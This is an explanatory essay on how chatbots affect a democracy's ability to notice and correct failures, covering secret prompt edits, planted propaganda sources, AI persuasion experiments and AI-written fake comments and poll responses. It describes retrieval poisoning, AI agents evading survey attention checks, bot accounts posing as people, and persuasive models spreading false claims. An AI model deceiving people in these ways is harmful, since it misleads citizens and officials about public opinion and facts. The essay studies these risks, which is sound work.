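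In each case users caught the problem, partly because Grok showed some of its reasoning and partly because the white genocide replies were so clumsy. A subtler change would be harder to catch. If a company edited a prompt to describe a scandal as "disputed", very few employees would need to know, and users would see a plausible answer. By contrast, reporters know when a newspaper owner kills their story and can take it elsewhere.

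Governments also have reason to put pressure on AI companies, and there are far fewer of these companies than newspapers. In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because, he said, their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The same month, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only AI models that were "ideologically neutral". This pressure is much milder than in China, where the state censors chatbots' answers, but American companies that want government contracts have an incentive to avoid answers that annoy the government.

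In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, went further. It proposed a policy statement under which a company that distorts its AI's answers for undisclosed ideological purposes could be breaking the law against deceiving consumers (FTC, 2026). The rule seems sensible and might have covered the secret instruction to protect Musk, but a government agency would decide which answers count as distorted. The agency's chairman said the final policy would advance Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, and in its announcement the agency accused Colorado's AI law of serving the state's own ideology.

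The law firm BCLP (2026) points out that a policy statement is the agency's least binding tool, and that this one is only a proposal. Companies may still change their AI systems' answers to avoid an investigation, and outsiders would struggle to detect this. An official judgment of accuracy would not settle disputes, because many people apparently judge the agencies by who is president. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 to 49 percent between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 percent.

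### Sources planted for chatbots to find

Outsiders who cannot edit a chatbot's prompt can try to influence the web pages it learns from or looks up. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material. According to The Decoder, one of its sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, so it seems poorly suited to reaching people. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* suggests that the network's real audience may be AI systems and calls the tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots.

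In 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. Riddle reports that 34 percent of the answers repeated the falsehoods and 48 percent debunked them, and that the chatbots declined to answer in the rest. Of the 450 answers, 56 linked to Pravda sites. Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard's conclusion that the network was "deliberately infiltrating" the material that chatbots retrieve.

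Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, reached a different conclusion. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok about claims linked to the Kremlin. Five percent of the answers contained disinformation and 8 percent linked to Kremlin-aligned sites, mostly with a warning about the source. They attribute this to data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover, where a web search may find little except propaganda. If planted text had changed the models themselves, falsehoods should also appear on well-covered subjects.

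The two tests measured different things, which explains much of the gap. NewsGuard started from stories it knew the network had spread, including obscure ones that few serious outlets would have reported. The phrasing of the questions also matters. *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (Desmarais, 2025) describes a study in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British think tank, asked four chatbots more than 300 questions about the war in Ukraine. Almost one in five answers linked to Russian state sources, and biased or malicious questions produced more of these links. An answer about what the Kremlin claims may properly cite the Kremlin, so a link is not an endorsement. Still, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported that Gemini had cited an outlet under EU sanctions for the claim that Ukraine was using dead soldiers' bodies in meat products.

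The data-void explanation is reassuring about Russia, but less so about democracy at home. Data voids form wherever there are few reporters, so a county that has lost its newspaper may have little independent coverage of its own government. Someone who asks a chatbot why the county rejected so many benefit claims may get an answer drawn mainly from the county's press releases. Publishers widen the gap when they block AI companies' web crawlers to protect their income. Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and elections, warns that chatbots will then rely more on whoever can flood the web with text written for chatbots.

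American campaigns are already writing for chatbots. Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched CampSight, a platform that tracks what language models produce about candidates and recommends ways to change it. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," its director, Eric Wilson, told *The Atlantic*. One specialist told WTOP (2026) that chatbots recommend candidates surprisingly readily. Voters are asking for these recommendations. The New Republic (2026) describes a man in Baltimore who spent about 20 hours researching his previous ballot and one hour on the next, with help from Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

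Much of this work is harmless or even useful. A candidate who publishes clear positions in text that machines can read gives voters better answers. Many strategists NOTUS interviewed thought the effort was not urgent, and the operatives who claim success have a service to sell. But an official can use the same methods to hide a mistake, and has more staff to do it than the people the mistake harmed. Voters who can recognize a campaign advertisement cannot easily tell that a campaign wrote the page behind a chatbot's neutral-sounding paragraph.

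### Are chatbots better than social media?

The philosopher Dan Williams, who writes the blog *Conspicuous Cognition*, argues that language models, though imperfect, may inform people better than social media does, partly because of incentives. Social media lets anyone publish and spreads what holds attention, while AI companies sell to customers who want accurate answers, including businesses that pay a lot for them. Chatbot answers therefore tend to follow expert opinion. Chatbots can also explain that opinion in plain language and respond patiently to each person's doubts, which most experts don't have time to do.

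Social media sets a low standard for accuracy. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018) traced about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that false ones were 70 percent more likely to be reposted than true ones. Full Fact found that chatbots resisted the main falsehoods in its questions, which suggests a real improvement over social media.

In a more direct test, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,858 people in Britain to research political issues with a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. This fits Williams's view, since a chatbot that matches a deliberate search probably informs people better than scrolling through social media, though the experiment did not include social media. It also involved issues that people had already written about at length, where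 chatbots do best. The researchers' survey found that about 13 percent of eligible voters had used chatbots for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election.

The incentives may not last. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, which gives it a reason to keep people talking. Users also reward answers that agree with them, and The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) describes the risk that personalized answers will confirm what people already believe. According to the Reuters Institute, people at the political extremes use chatbots for news more than average, but they also follow the news more closely, so their higher use is weak evidence that chatbots flatter them.

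Bias is the weaker part of the case for chatbots. Şimşek cites a 2026 study by Maarten Buyl and colleagues which found that models reflect their creators' ideology, with differences between countries. Within the United States, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 people to judge answers from 24 models on 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed. The study cannot show that the answers were wrong, because the facts on a question can favor one side and an accurate answer may then seem slanted.

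A slant shared by all the popular chatbots matters more than the same slant in one newspaper. Conservative and liberal papers each have a reason to look for the other side's mistakes, so together they cover both sides. If the chatbots all lean one way, a scandal on the side they favor could get a gentler summary everywhere. Nobody has yet tested whether this happens with real scandals. Westwood and colleagues also found that simply telling the chatbots to be neutral made people rate their answers as less slanted. A few companies could therefore reduce or increase the slant for most users within days.

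## Can automated persuasion mislead the public about what went wrong?

Automated persuasion is the deliberate use of AI systems to change people's opinions, whereas a chatbot that gives a wrong account of a scandal has usually just made an error. The people responsible for a failure often have their own explanation to offer. For example, a welfare agency whose software rejected thousands of valid claims might want the public to believe that fraud had risen, and it could have a chatbot tell this to anyone who asked. Voters who believed the chatbot would demand tougher checks on claimants instead of repayment. Researchers have measured how much such conversations can change people's opinions, but mostly about policies and candidates rather than who was to blame for a failure.

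### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points further toward the chatbot's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed with the statement, the difference was 15.2 points. These figures are differences in average agreement, not percentages of people who switched sides.

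In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, talking to a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, and 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained a month later. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) had already found that reading AI-written messages could shift Americans' views on policies such as a carbon tax. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from interaction in the United States, but the British experiments had a much larger sample and so were more likely to detect one.

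*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates instead of policies. Before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the researchers randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that backed one of the two leading candidates. Brief chats moved people in all three countries toward the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Among 2,306 Americans, a chatbot backing Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and a chatbot backing Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. The shifts were about 10 points in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118). Most Americans had probably made up their minds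 about Trump years earlier, which may explain the smaller shifts there.

The strongest evidence compares AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was a person or a machine. Three of the four experiments covered ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the questions, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics.

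| Persuader | Gain in agreement over the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best online workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 13 |

Coached debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at each point in their old conversations. They improved by only one point, which could be chance. Among people who began opposed to a policy, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a person.

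In the fourth experiment, participants chatted with an AI or a canvasser from a British fundraising firm, then could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for in the past. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers increased them by 7 pence.

These effects faded almost completely. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

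### Facts in bulk, and how many were false

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for the instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Lin and colleagues also found that their chatbots became much less persuasive when told not to use facts.

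In the experiments, giving the models information about the listener, including age, party and initial opinion, increased their persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. This gives little support to the common fear that AI will work out each voter's weaknesses and exploit them.

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested the same explanation by holding the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it no longer did better than the coached debaters. The limits also lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned, far more than their ratings of its warmth.

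Many of the claims were false. Across the 2025 experiments, an automated check rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate:

- A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when told to rely on information, and 78 percent of the time with other instructions.
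- The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the version from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.
- Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which of several possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used the reply it chose. With some freely available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

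The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive either. The false claims probably appear because a model that has to produce dozens of facts soon runs out of those it can recall correctly.

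Listeners in the 2026 experiments could not correct for persuaders' false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

The errors may also favor one side. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots backing right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia (2025). Vargiu and Nai's commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, attributes this to gaps in the models' knowledge and notes that it happened even though the models were instructed to be truthful. Even an honest campaign can therefore spread false claims by using a model with little information about its side's case.

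### A false account with plenty of detail

These findings matter for error correction because officials and reporters offer competing explanations of a failure, and whom people blame depends on which explanation they believe. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7 percent of them false. The average conversation in the experiments contained 5.6 such claims, 16 percent of them false. False claims would therefore rise from about one per conversation to between six and seven.

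If a reporter needs half an hour to check each claim, checking all 22 would take 11 hours, while the chatbot could produce them in a conversation of about ten minutes. The reporter might also never see the conversation, because a private chat leaves no public copy, unlike a television advertisement, which a rival campaign can record and complain about. Reporters could ask the agency's chatbot their own questions, as the journalists did in the European test of AI assistants, but they could not be sure that it gave everyone the same answers.

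The false account may also have an advantage because it can include more claims. Early in a scandal, reporters might have proved eight things about the software, while a chatbot that makes claims regardless of accuracy could produce 25 about fraud. If each extra claim added 0.3 points, as in the 2025 experiments, the false account would have an advantage of about five points. This estimate applies an average across hundreds of political issues to a case nobody tested. It also ignores the possibility that reporters have better evidence, such as a leaked memo that counts for more than a list of statistics. In the experiment where invented facts gave no advantage, the models argued about well-known policies and had plenty of genuine facts to use, whereas far fewer are available after a new failure.

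People may also be easier to persuade about a subject they have just heard of. In 2026, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew little about an issue and 5.4 points among people who knew more. The small shifts in American voters' views of Trump also fit this pattern.

The fading of a chatbot's persuasive effect protects a society less than it seems to, because some decisions come before the effect fades. If a legislative committee votes on the faulty software next week, the agency benefits from its chatbot's full effect, even if nearly all of that effect disappears within a year. Fading helps more with corrections that take years, such as an election long after the scandal, if the agency does not keep repeating its story. Nobody has yet measured the effect of repeated conversations.

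### From a paid survey to a whole country

All of these experiments paid people to take part, whereas an official spreading a misleading account would have to find listeners. The payment mattered less once a conversation had started. In 2025, participants could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average. It is harder to get people who have not volunteered for a study to start talking about politics. Participants in the study by Lin and colleagues also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which might have made them more skeptical or more willing to listen than people in a real campaign.

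In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, Zhongren Chen and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements among those who encountered them. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that chatbots in other experiments often did better than television advertisements, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. In *A framework to assess the persuasion risks large language model chatbots pose to democratic societies*, Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, including the cost of finding listeners, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But they concluded that campaigns could expand the ordinary methods much more easily, because few people will start a conversation with a campaign's chatbot.

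A chatbot changes public opinion less if it reaches few people. If an agency's chatbot moved the people it talked to by 13 points and reached 2 percent of voters, average opinion would shift by about a quarter of a point. If the effect on those people fell to 1.9 points after ten months, the average shift would be about 0.04 points, too small for any poll to detect. A quarter of a point might decide a very close referendum, but it would rarely keep a scandal from forcing a minister out.

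The calculation changes if the persuasion comes from an assistant that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics. If 20 percent of voters discussed the benefits scandal with their usual chatbot, and it pushed one account as effectively as the models in the experiments, average opinion would shift by 2.6 points without anyone needing to find an audience. Ordinary assistants have no instructions to push an account, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast. But a company could add such instructions, and the episodes with Grok's hidden prompt suggest that users would not always notice. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that AI companies could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to their products, because the companies decide which positions their models will argue for.

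Changing people's opinions also does not always change what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations full of information, the kind that shifts attitudes most, were less effective at getting people to take political action. It suits the agency if people who accept its account do nothing, but officials feel no pressure until people who accept the reporters' account act on it.

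An agency's opponents can use the same tools. If the claimants' lawyers ran an equally persuasive chatbot that reached the same people, the two effects might roughly cancel out. The technology is becoming cheap enough for this. In the 2025 experiments, a small model that can run on a laptop had an effect of about 6 points. Picking the most persuasive of several replies raised this to about 9, as much as a leading commercial model had achieved the previous year. In their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap, widely available persuasive AI could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals, but they also warn that it could give more influence to those who are already powerful. A small group may still lose to a government department that has the email addresses and phone numbers of everyone receiving benefits.

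Campaigns have started using AI to hold text conversations with voters, which may soon provide better evidence than surveys do. Some people will also use AI to run networks of fake accounts, which can make a false explanation look popular as well as plausible.

### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

Conversations with AI can also reduce false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed a neutral subject with the AI. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and about a quarter of believers stopped believing it. The effect was just as large two months later. The AI did not reduce belief in conspiracies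 that had really happened, which matters for people who correctly suspect a cover-up.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. The models that argued for assigned political positions in 2025 were much less accurate. They had to defend whichever side they were given, while a model that argues against a popular conspiracy theory can draw on years of published debunking.

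Later experiments help explain why the dialogues work. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the AI's instructions and found that the effect disappeared when it could not use facts and evidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the dialogues worked about equally well whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. So AI's ability to quickly produce specific information in response to what a person says makes it effective at both debunking and persuasion.

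A dishonest official could make an accurate chatbot less persuasive by calling it partisan, much as politicians discredit accurate reporting by calling it fake. In the experiment described in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to persuade people with a mistaken belief about economics to accept the view of most economists. It was less persuasive with people who had first read that it was politically biased against their party. Many Americans already think that chatbots lean left, so conservative voters would be especially likely to believe the official's claim.

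Debunking, like persuasion, has to reach people. Someone who is sure that fraud caused the rejections has little reason to ask a chatbot to prove otherwise. The participants in the conspiracy experiments had agreed to join a study, and they talked to an AI that the researchers had told to correct them.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

If both sides use AI, the truth has an advantage only if true accounts are easier to argue for than false ones. Costello and colleagues tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). They had 2,724 Americans each talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The chatbot argued for the theory with some people and against it with others. It raised belief about as much as it lowered it, both with and without OpenAI's standard safeguards. People rated the chatbot more favorably when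 it promoted the theory than when it debunked it.

Two other results were more encouraging. A later conversation in which a chatbot corrected the record reversed the new false beliefs. And when Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. False accounts therefore depend on false claims, at least when the evidence against them is strong, which gives true accounts an advantage. But a dishonest official would not give a chatbot that instruction, so this advantage depends on AI companies building accuracy into their models in a way that customers cannot remove. That safeguard would not cover free models that people can run and modify themselves.

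*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion by language models, describes the possibility that people will change their minds more often and for worse reasons. They might instead learn to distrust clever arguments, which could make them more careful or make them refuse to listen to anyone who disagrees. In the hopeful case, people learn to tell good arguments from bad ones, so the good ones win. The 2026 experiments offer little support for that case so far, since listeners did not notice false claims. But those listeners had only one conversation partner and nobody to point out the errors.

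*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on how AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs. Its 30 authors include Hackenburg, Lin, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, so researchers who ran the persuasion experiments and the debunking experiments agreed on the wording. They treat AI's power to persuade and manipulate as a present ability, and they say that feedback loops between people and AI systems are already making ideas more uniform. They are more cautious about other harms, describing the decline of thinking skills as people hand more of their thinking to AI as a risk and saying that feedback loops "may potentially" split society into groups that no longer share the same information. They think these effects probably reinforce one another, though no single experiment has measured this. They also think AI could improve public reasoning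 more than any earlier tool, but that this will not happen by default.

The best evidence that truth can win when both sides have AI comes from experiments with stricter rules. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two copies of a model argued for different answers to questions about a story. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could quote it to a judge, who could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges, because it helped the honest side more than the dishonest one.

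In these debates, both sides spoke to the same judge, each could answer the other, and the judge could verify quotations. A court hearing or a well-run committee hearing about the welfare software would have much the same features, but a conversation with the agency's own chatbot would have none of them. Automated persuasion is therefore a smaller threat to corrections that a court or committee can make than to corrections that need millions of voters, most of whom would hear one account at a time with nobody there to challenge it.

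## Can officials still tell what real citizens think?

Voters who understand a failure still have to make their demands known to the officials who can fix it. Elections are years apart and rarely decided by one issue, so between elections officials rely on letters, petitions, opinion polls and responses to public consultations. These used to be reasonable evidence of what people wanted, because someone had to take the time to write the letter or answer the pollster's questions. AI can now do both in seconds, so a thousand messages may come from only a few people.

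### Letters and consultation responses

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, invited comments on its plan to change the net neutrality rules. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, write in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that an organized campaign against the rules submitted more than 8 million comments, and one college student who supported the rules submitted 7 million. The fakes were easy to spot because only 6 percent of the 21.7 million comments were unique, but a language model could have written each one differently.

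Kreps and Kriner had tested this in 2020. They asked students to write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues and gave these to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as examples. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by the students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. Response rates to the two kinds differed by only 2 percent overall. The rates were almost identical on gun control and health care, but about 4 percent lower for the AI letters on policing, taxes and reproductive rights. A few of the AI letters contained obvious contradictions, such as one from "Rebecca Johnson" that described her as a single father.

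A reply may have come from an assistant, and it does not show that the letter influenced anyone. The students' letters did not come from real constituents either, so the legislators' offices also missed fakes written by people. AI mainly made the fakes quicker to write. At 15 minutes a letter, one person would need about four working years to write 32,398 different letters.

Since then, people have used AI this way to try to influence real decisions. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality regulator voted 7 to 5 against rules to phase out gas-powered appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished by Government Technology, traced the comments to CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. The regulator's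 staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written to the agency, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to investigate* (2026).

Three denials suggest that somebody used people's names without permission, but they don't show how often this happened. Many of the other senders may have agreed to the messages. Planning Magazine says only that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails. Board members may have had other reasons for their votes, although one changed vote would have produced a tie.

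A London case is clearer because it ended in a guilty plea. Murray's *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don't exist* describes how the head of a property company used AI to write objections to the nightclub Heaven in the names of invented neighbors. The court gave the company head a conditional discharge and ordered him to pay £111 in total, which is unlikely to deter a developer with millions at stake.

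Real people can also overwhelm an office. According to Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, one resident of the English Midlands sent more than 500 emails, all apparently written by AI, objecting to a single housing application. The emails included an error-filled 160-page critique of a 35-page document. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reports that Chris Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan found 84 cases in 11 countries in which public bodies or credible observers blamed AI for a surge in requests. Those bodies and observers may be wrong about the cause in some cases.

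Text written with AI can still express a real person's views. In *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders cite an estimate that AI helped to write a fifth of public submissions to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator. They point out that agencies can easily dismiss general comments in favor of specific ones, which most people lack the time to write. A disabled claimant who uses a chatbot to explain why the welfare agency wrongly rejected her is making a genuine complaint. If the agency filtered out AI text, it would discard her letter but still accept fake ones written by people.

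The better test is whether a real person endorses the message. Following this principle, England's Planning Advisory Service asks AI platforms, in its *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*, to disclose their help in a footer and not to encourage automated mass submissions. But anyone submitting comments from invented neighbors can use a general chatbot and delete any footer.

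### Opinion polls

Most online polls pay members of a panel a small sum to answer questions. Pollsters screen out bots and careless people with attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) describes building an AI agent that passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks. The agent is given an invented age, education, state and party. It remembers its earlier answers and types with plausible mistakes. When a question asked for something few people could do, such as reciting the Constitution, it usually claimed it couldn't.

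The agent could also slant a poll. Without instructions to favor a party, 38 percent of its answers backed a Republican for president in 2028. That share rose to 97 percent when Westwood told it to favor Republicans and fell to 1 percent when he told it to favor Democrats, though it still reported the party affiliation he had assigned it. He then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led.

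These numbers are small because the race was close. If a candidate leads by a share d among n real respondents, the number of fakes needed to produce a tie is

k = d × n

In a poll of 1,600 people, 16 fake respondents who all back the trailing side would erase a one-point lead. If 60 percent of people want the welfare agency to repay claimants and 40 percent do not, hiding that majority would take 320 fakes, or one in six of the enlarged sample. Fakes are therefore a greater danger to polls of close elections than to polls on a scandal that angers most people, though they could make that anger look weaker.

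Westwood showed that such an agent can work but did not show that anyone uses one. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for agents on seven platforms. They first gave 12 detection tests to AI agents and to 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught many agents but few people. Of the people, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6 percent on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, to 41 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed were probably people who looked up or pasted their answers, and the samples were small, at 76 to 205 respondents per platform.

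Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the alarm is exaggerated. Westwood's agent completed surveys but was never tested on a real panel, where companies check devices and watch accounts over time, and he did not release its code. One of these critics works for Prolific and another has advised it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a study funded by Prolific found text probably written by AI in fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in around 16 percent of 400 responses from another company. Both sides' measurements suggest that the quality of online data depends heavily on the supplier.

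Zhang and colleagues are reassured by how much it costs to evade their tests. The only agent they never caught, whose designer knew the tests in advance, cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so running it for the fee would lose money. But someone who wants to change a poll's result does not need to make a profit, and at that price 52 fake respondents would cost about $324. The harder part would be creating panel accounts and getting the pollster to select them.

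### Petitions and simulated movements

In American states that allow ballot initiatives, citizens can put a proposed law to a public vote by collecting enough signatures. Officials check the signatures against voter records, so invented people cannot sign, but David Altman (2026) worries in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* about AI's effect on the rest of the process. Altman, a political scientist in Chile, has argued that initiatives act as safety valves because they give people a peaceful way to press a grievance between elections. They have stayed fairly rare because they are hard to launch. Campaigners needed lawyers to draft a sound law and an organization to collect signatures, but AI can now write the draft and direct volunteers to likely supporters. AI accounts posing as supporters could then make the campaign look popular until real people join it.

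Altman makes the case with an invented story set in 2029, in which an AI-run campaign persuades a European country to vote for mass deportations. He does not document any initiative that AI ran. His examples of hasty votes are Hungary's 2025 consultation on Ukraine's accession to the European Union and Qatar's 2024 referendum on ending legislative elections. Governments organized both, and he does not claim that AI played a part. He also lists the 2016 Brexit vote as an early warning, although no chatbot at the time could have run such a campaign. Cheaper initiatives could also help democracies correct mistakes. For example, claimants without a lawyer could draft a law requiring the welfare agency to repay them.

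In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues argue that a group of AI agents could create false supporters by controlling thousands of accounts, each with its own personality and memory. The agents could join online communities, learn which messages work and coordinate with little supervision. Older bot networks repeated the same messages and needed people to run them, which made them expensive and fairly easy to detect. People judge what is reasonable partly by what others seem to think, so AI-run accounts could create a false consensus that real people then adopt. Officials who follow the same discussions would also misread the public.

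The known cases are much smaller. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Russian operation that had 968 accounts on X and used AI to create fictitious people, many of them supposedly American. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum for about four months and posted more than 1,700 comments. They reported that no user had suggested that AI wrote the comments. These cases show that AI accounts can pass as people in ordinary discussion, but not that a coordinated group of them has changed a government's decision. But the lack of a proven case is weak reassurance, because a successful operation would be hard to discover.

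### Genuine complaints that officials discount

Kreps and Kriner expect officials to respond to fakes by paying less attention to the volume of mail. They did not measure this, but an example shows how it could harm people whose complaints are real. Suppose the head of the welfare agency will order a review once she believes 200 people have complained, and 300 real claimants write to her. If she assumes one letter in ten is fake, she counts 270 complaints and orders the review. If she has read about the Southern California emails and assumes half are fake, she counts 150 and does not order it.

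Nobody has to send a fake letter for this to happen. An official who wants to ignore complaints also gains an excuse, much as politicians do when they call genuine recordings fake. Polls could be open to the same dismissal. In a March 2026 poll, 80 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that bots were answering surveys used to inform public decisions, according to New Instruments' *Who Answered This Survey?*

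The agency head could avoid the mistake by having her staff phone 20 of the writers, chosen at random. If all 20 confirm their letters, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 14 percent of the letters are fake. At least 258 would then be genuine, which is enough for a review. The calls take an afternoon, but they help only if the staff make them before the decision and people answer.

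Schmitz, Hammond and Chan warn that governments are more likely to introduce fees and other barriers than to expand their capacity. A fee would deter many fakes, but also people who have just lost their benefits.

### Identity checks

An agency could instead accept comments only from people who prove their identity. This would have stopped the invented neighbors in London, but it would also discourage people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A caseworker who knows why the software is rejecting valid claims might lose her job if she signed her comment, and claimants might fear that complaining would hurt their case.

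Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, describe how the online discussion platforms Pol.is and deliberation.io verify participants' identities but let them post under pseudonyms. This hides a caseworker's identity from other participants, but not from anyone who can obtain the platform's records.

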